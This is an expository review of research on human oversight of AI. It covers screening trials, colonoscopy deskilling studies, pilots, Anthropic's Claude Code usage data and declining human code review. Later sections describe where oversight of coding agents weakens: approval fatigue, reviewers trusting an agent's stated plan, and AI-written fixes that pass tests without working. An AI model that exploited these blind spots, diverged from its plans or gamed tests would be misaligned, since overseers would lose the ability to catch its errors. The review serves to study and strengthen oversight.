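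AI has helped doctors most in screening. In a Swedish trial with more than 105,000 women, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading, and the AI cut their reading workload by 44%. Cancers found between screenings were no more common with AI. Sánchez suggests that AI helps more in screening because a radiologist can check a flagged spot quickly, whereas checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. No trial has tested that explanation directly. If it is correct, a reviewer of AI-written code needs something she can check quickly, such as a failing test, more than a fluent summary of why the change is safe.

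### The case for removing the human checker

If AI is better than people at a task and people make its answers worse, a company could improve accuracy by removing the people. In the hotel-review experiment, the AI alone was four percentage points more accurate than people working with it. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than doctors who were using it. The number of such tasks grows every year as AI improves. Human checkers also cost money, and they can create false confidence, because managers and customers may assume that a checker has caught the errors when she has only clicked "approve".

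Margondai and colleagues accept much of this argument. They want companies to stop adding people to AI processes just to show compliance. They think people should set goals, handle exceptions and evaluate results where they have the expertise, and companies should openly automate the rest. This is more honest than nominal oversight and probably safer, since a company that admits nobody is checking has more reason to build other safeguards.

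Average accuracy gives every error the same weight. Suppose an AI makes 10,000 decisions and gets 100 wrong. Five of those errors cost £100,000 each and the rest cost £100 each, for a total of £509,500. A checker corrects four of the serious errors and 16 of the minor ones, but wrongly changes 60 good decisions, each at a cost of £100. Accuracy falls from 99% to 98.6%, so researchers who measured only accuracy would recommend removing the checker, even though she reduces the total cost of errors to £113,900.

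The checker's value depends on her catching the serious errors. If she caught only one of the five, she would save about £96,000, which is less than her pay at £10 a case. Defending the use of checkers therefore requires evidence that people catch serious errors, and the trials give only partial support. Radiologists missed many of the errors that researchers planted, but very experienced radiologists correctly rated 45.5% of the mammograms on which the AI's suggestion was wrong. An AI working alone would have got all of those wrong. Most of the consultants also solved the problem that Boston Consulting Group had chosen so that the AI would fail. Wrong advice made these people less accurate than unaided experts, but the results were still much better than they would have been with no human check.

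Checkers may also contribute more if they judge independently. Berger and colleagues note that statistically combining separate human and AI judgements reliably produces better results than either alone. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that, across more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases, groups that combined people and AI were more accurate than either doctors or AI systems alone, because people and machines made different errors. Doctors still have to diagnose the cases themselves, so the hospital saves little of their time, but they keep practising their skills.

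These experiments measure the AI while it works, but a company may also need people to take over during an outage, as modelled in *Managing the Human Fallback*. That need is a good reason to keep people who can do the work, but a weaker reason to have them check every output. A hospital could let the AI read most scans alone and have its radiologists read some without it. Those radiologists would probably be better prepared for an outage than colleagues who spent the day approving the AI's reports.

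### Designs that make people think first

Researchers call designs that make people think before they can accept an AI's answer "cognitive forcing". A reviewer might have to record her own judgement first, wait before the AI's answer appears, or answer questions about the problem. Each of these takes time, and people may dislike the designs that work best. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which the design that most reduced over-reliance on AI-written plans was not the one participants found most helpful.

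Some evidence supports having people commit to a judgement before they consult AI. Kewenig and colleagues cite one trial in which students who had to produce ideas before consulting a language model did no better at first, but gained the most on a later task without AI. In another, withholding unrestricted AI at the start of a piece of knowledge work preserved people's critical thinking and memory of the material, and improved the quality of their work, as long as they had enough time.

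Judging first can help oversight because a radiologist who has already marked a suspicious area can't overlook it when the AI fails to flag it. But she might search less carefully if she knows that the AI will look afterwards. Judging first could also make it harder for people to accept good advice. If the doctors in Goh and colleagues' trial were too attached to their first impressions, having to write them down might have strengthened the attachment. Judging first therefore seems best suited to tasks where following wrong advice is the main danger. To know whether it had helped, a company would have to measure both how often people follow wrong advice and how often they reject good advice.

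Kewenig and colleagues tested panels that prompt people to plan when they write with AI. They asked 297 people to write two workplace briefs with GPT-5.3, one on a four-day week for city employees and one on hybrid working. For the first brief, half of them had to use the panels, which the researchers call a metacognitive scaffold because they are meant to help people think about their own thinking. One panel had questions about the message, the reader and the aim. Another offered ways to analyse the problem and structure the brief. Everyone wrote the second brief with the AI but without the panels.

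| Panels group compared with the others | First brief | Second brief, no panels |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, scored by an AI grader | 0.29 standard deviations higher | 0.21 standard deviations higher |
| Quality, scored by people on a four-point scale | 0.44 points higher | 0.43 points higher |
| Average time | 27.8 v 16.4 minutes | 10.8 v 10.6 minutes |
| Reported mental load, from 1 to 10 | 4.7 v 4.0 | 4.1 v 3.9 |
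| Recalled the topic three days later | 65% v 46% | 54% v 38% |

The panels raised quality modestly, and the benefit lasted into the next task, where people who had used them also gave the AI clearer instructions. Human graders scored only 107 of the 594 briefs, and their scores may partly reflect layout, since briefs written with the panels had more headings. The gain was smaller when an AI graded the text without formatting.

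People with the panels took about 70% longer on the first brief, rated the AI 0.34 points less helpful on a five-point scale and felt less in control. A company that chose its tools by asking staff which they preferred would probably reject this one. All five researchers work for Microsoft, which sells AI writing tools, but reporting these drawbacks is unlikely to help it sell them.

In this trial, people who spent longer did not write better briefs once Kewenig and colleagues had accounted for who used the panels. The planning therefore seems to have mattered more than the extra time, and a delay may do little for someone who doesn't use it to plan. This evidence is indirect, because the trial didn't impose a delay by itself.

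A more basic limit for oversight is that the trial measured how well people directed an AI and didn't test whether they could find its mistakes or write a brief without it. The memory result is also weak. Only 159 people returned after three days, and they only had to name the topics they had written about, which takes very little understanding of the work. Even so, more than half of those who had written without the panels failed to do this for the first brief.

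Telling people how confident the AI is would take much less time. In their 2024 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that showing the AI's confidence made no significant difference to how well the person and the AI did together. One reason may be that a confidence figure is useful only if it tracks accuracy. Margondai and colleagues cite research in which earlier language models mostly gave confidence figures of 80 to 100%, whether their answers were right or wrong.

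Explanations also have mixed results. In the 2026 update, AI helped people more when it explained itself, but *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. In a separate project using simulations and data from 557 decision-makers, Margondai and colleagues found that features designed to make AI more transparent improved people's sense of when to trust it. The features also made some people feel less autonomous, with the largest drop among extraverts.

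### Whether any of these designs preserves skill

None of these trials shows that a design preserves unaided skill over months. Most of them measured performance within a session, and the longest follow-up in Kewenig and colleagues' trial was three days. Vaccaro and colleagues say that even the 420 papers in their update do not establish how working with AI affects learning or skill retention.

Better checking now is weak evidence of better skill later. The guided tutor in Turkish schools helped students in practice but not in the exam. Similarly, planning panels could improve a consultant's reports for a year while she forgot how to write one alone. Asking people to judge before they see the AI's answer is the most promising design for skill because it makes them do some of the work themselves. But a reviewer who knows that the answer is coming may soon start recording a quick guess. A trial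 would have to test reviewers without the AI after several months and check whether they were still making a real judgement each time.

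## Before-and-after studies of skill in workplaces

To learn whether AI weakens existing skills, researchers need to test experienced workers without AI after they have used it for a while. Few have done so, and their results conflict. Soon after Polish doctors started using AI, they found fewer precancerous growths when working without it than before, while doctors in Norway and Japan showed no clear loss. Customer-support agents kept some of the improvement they had made with an AI tool when the tool went down.

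### What happened in four Polish clinics

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma or cancer. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers, so hospitals use the rate to judge doctors' work. But the rate also depends on how many patients have adenomas.

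*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) draws on records from four centres that installed an AI detector in late 2021. The detector marks suspected growths on the doctor's screen. As part of a trial, it came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the researchers could compare the same 19 doctors' unaided work before and after its arrival. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

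| Period | Colonoscopies | With an adenoma or cancer | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months before AI | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| Three months after, AI off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| Three months after, AI on | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

In colonoscopies done without AI, the detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Chance is unlikely to explain the whole fall, though the true change could be small. The doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per colonoscopy as before, and eight cancers compared with six before. The adenomas they missed may mostly have been less dangerous, but advanced growths are too rare for a study of this size to determine this.

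### Other explanations for the fall

Adjusting for the patients' age and sex barely changed the result. The share of men rose from 38% to 45%, which should have raised the detection rate, because men have more adenomas. The median age fell from 62 to 59, which should have lowered it. Doctors found adenomas in 36% of patients aged 60 or over and in 15% of younger ones, so even a drop of six percentage points in the share of older patients would have lowered the rate by only a little over one percentage point.

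A bigger problem is that the reason for the examination was missing for 35% of patients before AI and 40% afterwards. This reason can make a large difference to how often doctors find polyps. In a Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 56% of patients having check-ups after earlier polyps or cancer, compared with 30% of those who came because of symptoms. Poland also suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the Polish study. The centres used the freed appointments to see more people from their waiting lists, who may have differed from earlier patients in ways the records don't show.

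The results with AI on are consistent with this explanation. An earlier trial found that the same detector raised detection by about a fifth. If the doctors were as skilled as before and found adenomas in 22.4% of the winter patients because fewer of them had any, the AI should have raised that rate to about 27%. The actual rate with AI was 25.3%. But the results would look the same if the doctors had become less skilled and the AI had made up for part of the loss.

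The doctors may also have been busier. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose by about three-quarters, from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that this left doctors tired or short of time. The increase probably overstates the extra work, since some of the new appointments replaced screening ones. However, a doctor who hurries will find fewer adenomas, whatever her skill, and Budzyń and colleagues had no data on withdrawal time, which is how long a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera out. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that withdrawal time could have made a significant difference.

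Season is another possible cause, because the period before AI was mostly autumn and the period after it was mostly winter. All four centres installed the detector within three weeks, so anything else that changed that winter would look like an effect of AI. Records from the previous winter, or from similar centres without AI, would have helped rule out such causes.

Budzyń and colleagues think it unlikely that such experienced doctors were already getting better or worse, because skills like theirs change little in three months. This argument also counts against deskilling. Osmani doubts that someone with 27 years of experience could lose real skill so quickly, and the doctors were still practising, since the AI was off for almost half of the later colonoscopies. At the usual rate of skill loss in Caosun and Aral's model, three months of working this way would reduce a worker's skill by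 about 4%, but the detection rate fell by about a fifth. Either this skill fades far faster than in the model or most of the drop had another cause.

The fall also varied widely by centre and by the doctor's sex. Detection fell by 12 percentage points at the centre with the highest starting rate (39.7%), but by only about one and four points at the two centres with the lowest starting rates. The rate for the five female doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, and for the 14 male doctors from 25.2% to 22.4%. If the women's rate had stayed the same, the overall fall would have been only about two points.

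Budzyń and colleagues suggest that regression to the mean, the tendency for unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones, may have contributed to the decline. This could explain why results fell furthest at the best centres, but it doesn't explain why the average fell, unless the doctors as a group performed unusually well that autumn.

### Lost skill or less effort

Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that reliance on AI makes doctors "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without it. That would be a change in effort, although they use the word deskilling in their title. They cite an eye-tracking experiment by Troya and colleagues in which doctors moved their eyes less when a detector was on. A doctor who kept this habit when working without AI could miss an adenoma at the edge of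 the screen that she would still recognise if she looked at it.

In a letter with the same title as the original article, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest another possibility, which they call skill reallocation. Doctors who can rely on the AI to spot growths may pay more attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to do about a growth. This would be sensible when the AI is on but risky when it is off.

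The hospital needs to know why doctors missed adenomas because the remedy depends on the cause. If the doctors have stopped searching carefully, a reminder might be enough, whereas lost skill would take practice to restore. The hospital could find out by showing them recorded colonoscopies with known adenomas and telling them it was a test. Doctors who did as well as before on the recordings but badly in the clinic would probably have a problem with attention.

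In their reply to van de Sande and colleagues and other critics, Budzyń and two co-authors describe their work as "hypothesis-generating" and call for rigorous trials to test whether the effect is real. That description is fair, and much more cautious than many of the headlines about the study.

### What later colonoscopy studies found

The Norwegian study by Pedersen and colleagues is the most direct follow-up. Thirteen doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies in all, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Seven of them were inexperienced, with 100 to 1,000 previous colonoscopies, and the other six had done more than 1,000. The researchers counted how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a measure that doesn't need laboratory results.

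| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly better or worse after the AI than before it. The inexperienced doctors seem to have kept more than half of their improvement, but nearly all of this remaining gain disappeared once Pedersen and colleagues allowed for differences between doctors. The three with the lowest rates before AI did only 56 colonoscopies together in the last phase, which pushed up the group's average. With so few examinations, the study could also easily have missed a modest lasting effect. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with anything from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two.

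These results don't refute the Polish ones. The experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it. Some doctors also found its sound signal disturbing. The measure excludes polyps smaller than 5 mm, which account for much of the increase in detection with AI.

The timing also differed, since the Polish doctors were alternating between days with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear after doctors stop using AI. That would fit a change in habits, though doctors could also have regained lost skill through practice. Yuichi Mori, who co-wrote both studies, told Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, that more research is needed to confirm the effect.

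A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), came closer to the Polish arrangement. It followed one centre for three years with AI in half of its examination rooms, so doctors worked both with and without it. The study covered 53 doctors and 4,712 colonoscopies (*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al*, 2026). Detection without AI did not decline. Doctors who started with a detection rate of at least 25% continued to improve in examinations without AI, while the others showed no significant change.

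Three years is long enough for doctors to improve through ordinary experience, which could have hidden a loss of skill caused by AI. The patients examined with and without AI may also have differed. In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, Henry and East (2026) noted that doctors had found more invasive cancers without AI, and suggested that the detector distracts doctors with trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura's team reported 31 cancers without AI and 16 with it. The team argued that the cancers, which averaged about 2 cm, were too large for AI to have made much difference, and that hidden differences between the patients were a more likely explanation. If so, the patients were imperfectly matched, which makes the reassuring result about skill a little less certain.

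AI may even help during training. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three Polish doctors who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it. In their first 1,000 unaided colonoscopies each, the AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5% of patients and the others in 30.3%. The AI-trained doctors also appeared to spend about a minute longer on inspections, perhaps because they had learned to look carefully from the detector's frequent alerts.

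Although the study covered 6,000 patients, each group had only three doctors, so one naturally gifted trainee could account for much of the difference. The result is still evidence against assuming that people who learn with AI will be worse without it.

*Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a September 2026 review, calls the colonoscopy evidence on deskilling inconsistent. The Polish study gives hospitals good reason to measure unaided detection separately, which takes little extra work if they already record detection rates, but it doesn't justify assuming that AI has made their doctors worse.

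### A year with cancer specialists

Skill may also fade too slowly for a three-month study to detect. Ehsan and colleagues (2026) studied cancer specialists' use of AI for a year and found that early gains in efficiency had hidden a gradual dulling of expert judgement, which they called "intuition rust".

The term describes a loss that is hard to measure. A detection rate measures how often doctors find something, but a specialist's intuition may be only a sense that a treatment plan looks wrong. She could lose some of it without making more mistakes, as long as the AI's plans were good. Her own sense that her judgement has dulled is also uncertain evidence, since people can misjudge how AI affects them, as the students in the Turkish trial did. Blind tests on cases with planted errors, at the start and end of the year, would show whether specialists had become worse at spotting a bad plan.

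### Accountants and pilots before modern AI

Older forms of automation provide evidence over much longer periods. In 2018, information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila and his colleagues published a study of accountants who had used an automated, non-AI accounting system for more than a decade. Lenharo reports that when the accountants lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

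This is a clearer case of deskilling than the Polish study. After more than ten years, the staff no longer knew how to do the tasks, whereas the Polish study found slightly worse performance. The loss could stay hidden while the system did the tasks, because the accounts would not have revealed what the staff had forgotten. To find out, a manager would have had to switch the system off or ask someone to do the work without it.

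The study covers one group of accountants, so it shows that this kind of loss can happen but not how common it is. An accountant who has forgotten a procedure can usually look it up or ask a colleague, though this may delay the accounts. A pilot with a failing instrument has much less time to do either.

In a simulator study, Casner and colleagues (2014) found that airline pilots who relied on automation kept their manual control skills better than the thinking skills they needed to fly by hand, such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display. A pilot might therefore hold the aircraft steady while heading in the wrong direction, and an employer who tested only how steadily she flew would miss the more serious problem.

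Manual control still benefits from practice. Gan and Gan describe simulator tests by Ebbatson and colleagues (2010) in which pilots' manual handling was related to how much they had flown recently. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a precision approach, in which a pilot follows a set path down to the runway. Recent practice predicted their manual flying performance better than total flying experience or time since flight school. This is consistent with Casner and colleagues' results, because manual control can fade more slowly than other skills but still decline without practice.

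The link with recent practice doesn't prove that practice made the difference. Pilots who are good at flying by hand may choose to do it more often, and pilots on short routes make more landings than those on long ones. But the link is a reason not to judge readiness by years of service. A programmer with 20 years of experience who has spent the last two approving an AI agent's code may be less ready to take over from the agent than a colleague with five years of experience who still writes some of her own code.

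### Support agents whose AI tool went down

The best evidence that people can keep what they learn from AI at work comes from a study of customer-support agents. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 agents at one firm that introduced an AI assistant, which suggested replies while the agents dealt with customers. According to Tsipursky's summary in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (2026), agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average, and newer and less skilled agents gained the most.

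During outages, when agents had to answer customers without the assistant's suggestions, those who had used it kept some of their higher productivity. Less experienced agents had also begun to communicate more like the firm's stronger performers. The most likely explanation is that agents remembered some of the good ways to handle common problems that the assistant had shown them.

An outage is a useful test because agents cannot prepare for it and, unlike the participants in Liu and colleagues' experiments, have real customers waiting.

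The test also has weaknesses. New agents improve with experience whether or not they have AI, so a fair comparison needs agents with similar experience who did not yet have the tool. Outages may also happen at unusual times, such as when the firm's other systems are failing and customers have different problems. And an agent who remembers a useful phrase from that morning may forget it after six months without the assistant. Tsipursky rightly calls the outage evidence suggestive.

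The average may also hide losses among the best agents, who had less to learn from the assistant. If some of them became worse at working alone, larger gains among the beginners could have outweighed those losses. The number of issues resolved per hour is also a poor measure of oversight. An agent could become faster at ordinary requests without becoming better at noticing when the AI suggests the wrong refund policy.

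### Why some people lose skill and others keep it

Differences in prior skill may partly explain these results. New support agents had little skill to lose and a lot to learn, whereas the Polish doctors had decades of experience and probably learned little from the boxes the AI displayed on the screen. The same tool could therefore help a company's junior staff while making its senior staff worse. The colonoscopy studies only partly support this idea, because the AI-trained doctors in Poland did well without AI, but the inexperienced Norwegians did not clearly keep what they had gained.

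How much of the task the person still does probably matters more. A support agent reads the suggestion, decides whether to use it, and sees how the customer responds. Tsipursky suggests that this feedback helps people learn, in contrast to students who copy a complete answer. The accounting system gave people no practice at the tasks it had taken over. The AI detector falls between the two, since the doctor still carries out the whole colonoscopy but can leave some of the searching to the machine, which shows her where a growth is but doesn't teach her how to search for the next one.

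Slow feedback may help explain why a loss of skill can continue. A customer support agent who gives a bad answer often finds out within a minute because the customer complains, but a doctor who misses an adenoma sees what looks like a normal bowel and may never hear about the cancer that develops years later. Feedback on reviews of AI-written code is closer to that in colonoscopy, so companies should be cautious about applying the encouraging results from customer support to people who check AI for rare errors.

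These explanations are guesses, because no study varied people's experience, their share of the work and the speed of feedback separately. The studies also differ in how long people used the automation and what they measured. A firm could test some of the explanations by giving similar staff different versions of a tool, such as one that suggests an answer and one that completes the task, and then comparing how well they work without the tool.

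Firms could also repeat the outage analysis with little extra work, because many already record when their AI tools fail and how much work their staff complete. This would work well for customer support, where an hour's outage can affect thousands of conversations, but badly for code review, where a team might approve only a few changes in that hour and take months to discover that one was faulty. Code review teams would learn more from testing their reviewers on planted errors with the AI switched off.

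## Usage records and interviews on supervising AI agents

Software companies record who wrote, reviewed and approved each change to their code, and coding agents log the steps they take. These records cover thousands of people doing real work. They show agents working for longer between check-ins while people look closely at a smaller share of the code. Much of the checking isn't recorded, but developers describe some of it in interviews.

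### From about 10 actions to about 20

For *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. It also analysed 200,000 transcripts of staff using Claude Code, from February and August of that year.

| Average per transcript | February 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Longest run of actions without human input | 9.8 | 21.2 |
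| Messages from the person | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| Estimated difficulty of the task, from 1 to 5 | 3.2 | 3.8 |

An action here is a step such as editing a file or running a command. Over six months, staff gave Claude harder tasks and stepped in a third less often. Anthropic concluded that Claude required less oversight, but the transcripts show only that people oversaw it less during the session. They don't show how much of the code engineers read afterwards.

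In Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, more than half of the staff said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of their work to Claude, the lowest of five bands. That band includes both people who would delegate nothing and people who would hand over one day's work a week. The question didn't define full delegation, so some respondents may have meant work that needs no checking and others work that needs only a quick look. Still, the staff reported using Claude in 59% of their work on average, so they must have felt that a good deal of it needed supervision. One engineer estimated that at least 70% of the job had become reviewing and revising code rather than writing it.

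The best models available to them were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, which are far behind the agents companies use now. The direction of change in these figures is more informative than their levels.

### The engineers' "paradox of supervision"

Anthropic uses the phrase "paradox of supervision" for the problem that supervising Claude takes coding skills that may fade through using Claude. One engineer said, "I worry much more about the oversight and supervision problem" than about keeping the skills for their own sake. In the engineer's view, losing them would matter mainly because it would make AI less safe to use on important tasks.

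Another engineer described how the loss might happen. Someone who debugs a hard problem by hand reads a lot of documents and code that turn out to be irrelevant to the problem but help them learn how the system works. Claude goes straight to the problem, so the engineer learns less. In Gan and Gan's terms, this engineer is losing awareness of the system and perhaps also missing practice at diagnosis.

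A security engineer described a solution Claude had proposed as "really smart in the dangerous way", like an idea from a very talented junior colleague. Someone with less experience might have accepted it.

Not everyone was worried. One engineer admitted to losing skills but thought "those skills could come back if they ever needed to", though a skill that takes weeks to come back is of little use in an outage. Another rejected the idea of getting rusty, saying that coding would never go back to how it was before AI. That may be right about writing code, but the worry about checking it remains.

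The engineers reduced the danger by mostly delegating work they could easily check. But some also used Claude for work they knew little about if it seemed simple, and people who don't know a system well can misjudge which of its problems are simple.

These are opinions from employees of Anthropic, which makes the tool, and their answers were not anonymous. About half responded to posts on internal channels. Anthropic contacted the others directly, and 31% of the people it contacted this way replied. It interviewed the first 53 people who agreed, so people with strong views are probably overrepresented. Nobody tested whether the interviewees' skills had declined.

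### Twice the output and half the close reading

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of merged changes per engineer within a year. Ten months later, the number had roughly doubled.

| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
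|---|---|---|
| Changes per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Lines in the median change | 35 | 61 |
| Changes that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Changes that an AI reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

AI may not explain all of the increase in output. He and colleagues compared developers who had started using AI with coworkers who hadn't in the same month, and attributed a rise of about 1.5 times to AI. The rest of the increase came in early 2026 and affected everyone at once. Better models and AI reviewers could have caused it, but so could something unrelated to AI.

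The effect on reviewers is clearer. The number of changes at the company tripled while the number of human reviewers grew by only half, so each had twice as many changes to review, and the changes were longer. The company coped mainly by giving the work to AI reviewers, and later it approved some changes automatically.

The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. Because the number she commented on stayed constant, the pattern suggests that she had a fixed amount of time for close reading and gave the extra changes whatever time was left. A silent approval doesn't prove that she was careless, since she may have read the change and found nothing wrong.

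Reviewers don't seem to have been more lenient towards AI-written changes. He and colleagues compared changes labelled as AI-written with others by the same person in the same month, adjusting for size. Human reviewers were just as likely to review the AI-written changes and wrote about 9% more comments on them, and these changes took about 20% longer to go from first review to merge. The company attached the labels, and AI-written changes may have been harder in ways that their size doesn't capture. Even so, the drop in human review seems to have come from how the company handled the volume of changes, and it affected human-written code too.

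### What a flat revert rate can miss

A revert undoes a change after it has been merged, usually because something broke. The share of reverts among the company's changes fell slightly as output doubled. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, which is all He and colleagues claim.

Developers revert a change only if somebody notices the fault. A change that opens a security hole no attacker has found yet therefore counts as a success, and so does one that works but makes the code harder to maintain.

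Developers also often repair a fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all changes. He and colleagues could not tell whether the fixes were for old bugs or faults in new AI-written code. They checked whether developers followed their AI-written changes with fixes in the same repository more often than with new features, and found no difference over one or two weeks. This result is somewhat reassuring, but the check would miss a bug that took a month to surface or that a colleague fixed.

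Rapid growth also makes the revert rate look lower than it is. Suppose a team merges 100 changes a month and reverts four of them a month later. If it doubles its output and the new code is just as faulty, it will merge 200 changes in the first month but revert only the four from the month before. The measured rate falls from 4% to 2%, then returns to 4% when the team reverts the new faulty changes. Most reverts probably happen in less than a month, so the real distortion is likely to be smaller.

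The more serious gap for oversight is that a revert rate measures the people and the AI reviewer together. In Gan and Gan's model, the organisation with the best automated checker misses the fewest errors on an ordinary day but has the weakest human reviewers. Its revert rate would be low until the checker failed. The company that He and colleagues studied could have the same revert rate whether its reviewers were as good as ever or could no longer find a serious bug alone.

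### Who reviews AI-written code elsewhere

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) also reports less review of AI-assisted work, in a much larger set of projects. It covers repositories from 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the changes with no trace of AI, a share that had hardly changed since early 2024. For changes with traces of AI, the share was typically about eight percentage points lower. It was below 30% for "fleet operators", who run many agents. But only about half of their changes had been reviewed in early 2024, before they had agents, so part of the gap reflects who they are and what they work on.

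By June 2026, the number of comments human reviewers wrote per thousand lines of code had fallen to 36% of its early 2024 level for changes with traces of AI and 46% for other changes. The two groups may differ less than they appear to, because only 17% of changes had traces of AI and many developers don't disclose using it. Comments could also have fallen because automated reviewers had already dealt with the small points.

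Open-source projects check code written without AI more carefully when it comes from strangers than when it comes from core members. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found the reverse for changes that people made with AI. Contributors with little ownership of the code got approval faster and with less scrutiny than core members. Most changes made with AI closed without any explicit review, though some may have been trivial, and a maintainer can read a change without leaving a record.

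At Google DeepMind, a person had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as reported in Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that AI writes three-quarters of Google's new code. Both figures can be true because an engineer can steer a change without typing any of it. The 88% figure doesn't measure how closely people were involved, since an engineer who typed one sentence of instructions and an engineer who rewrote half the code could both count as steering or contributing. A person could also have reviewed the other 12% of changes at the end, so the figure doesn't show that those changes went unchecked.

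### What developers check and what they skip

In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found four kinds of oversight work. Developers configure the agent before giving it a task, for example by restricting what it may touch. They also plan the work with it, watch it while it runs, and review the finished code.

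Company records mostly capture the review at the end. A developer who has spent an hour on the plan may have good reason to approve the code quickly, and if she gives clear instructions at the start, the agent will need fewer messages from her later. Some of the decline in human input at Anthropic could therefore reflect better preparation, although this would look the same as neglect in the records.

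Some developers also took shortcuts, such as treating passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Tests catch only the faults that their author thought of, and if the agent wrote the tests, they may reflect the same misunderstanding that caused the bug. Dhanorkar and colleagues cite research on AI-written fixes that passed the tests but didn't work.

Others read the agent's plan and assumed the agent would follow it. Mitchell and colleagues, who discuss these interviews, call this treating the plan as a "faithful proxy" for the agent's behaviour. It saves a lot of reading, but it fails when the agent departs from the plan or carries out a good plan badly. Developers also relied on agents too much when working slightly outside their expertise, such as in an unfamiliar programming language.

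These shortcuts are reasonable, because a developer who read every line and retraced every step would lose much of the time the agent had saved her. Dhanorkar and colleagues conclude that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight. But when a shortcut works nearly every time, the developer has little warning before it fails.

Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same technology company as the researchers, because developers elsewhere were often reluctant to discuss confidential work. All of them chose to use agents regularly. The interviews are good evidence that these practices exist among skilled users, but not of how common they are. Less experienced developers may well find checking harder.

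*Hedwig* (2026) proposes a way to adjust how much a coding agent may do alone, and its small survey found similar concerns. Of 21 users, nearly all with at least eight years of programming experience, 13 worried about subtle bugs getting through review and 12 worried about losing their understanding of their own code. The second worry is about awareness more than skill, since an excellent programmer could still lose track of how their code works.

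### Saying yes a hundred times a day

Many agents ask permission before they run a command or change a file. These requests are meant to let developers oversee the agent, but nearly all of them are harmless. If 99 out of 100 are safe, a developer who approves every request will be right 99% of the time and will finish sooner than a colleague who reads them all. Reading carefully only makes a difference when a request is unsafe, and by then the developer may have stopped doing it.

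Mitchell and colleagues cite several sources that describe this fatigue, including developers' own accounts of how dull the work becomes, but they didn't measure it. They also cite research by Ancker and colleagues on how clinical staff respond to repeated computer alerts. Tired doctors dismiss the warning and tired developers grant permission, in each case the quickest way to make the message go away.

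Fatigue may explain some of the silent approvals that He and colleagues counted, although lack of time would explain them equally well. Checking whether a reviewer's approvals get faster over a day, even when the changes are no simpler, could distinguish the two.

Asking less often is the obvious remedy, and many users want it. In the *Hedwig* survey, 11 of the 21 respondents preferred the agent to check in at important milestones, and two more wanted to hear from it only if something risky or unexpected happened. Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting the agent finish a logical unit of work before showing the person all of it. Each review then takes longer, and the agent may already have done something irreversible, so a company would still need to require approval in advance for actions such as deleting a database.

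### Whether oversight degrades the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues go further and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They say that extended use of AI weakens the attention, judgement and knowledge people need to supervise it, and that current agents make this worse. Their position paper contains no new experiment, and the evidence is stronger for some parts of the argument than for others.

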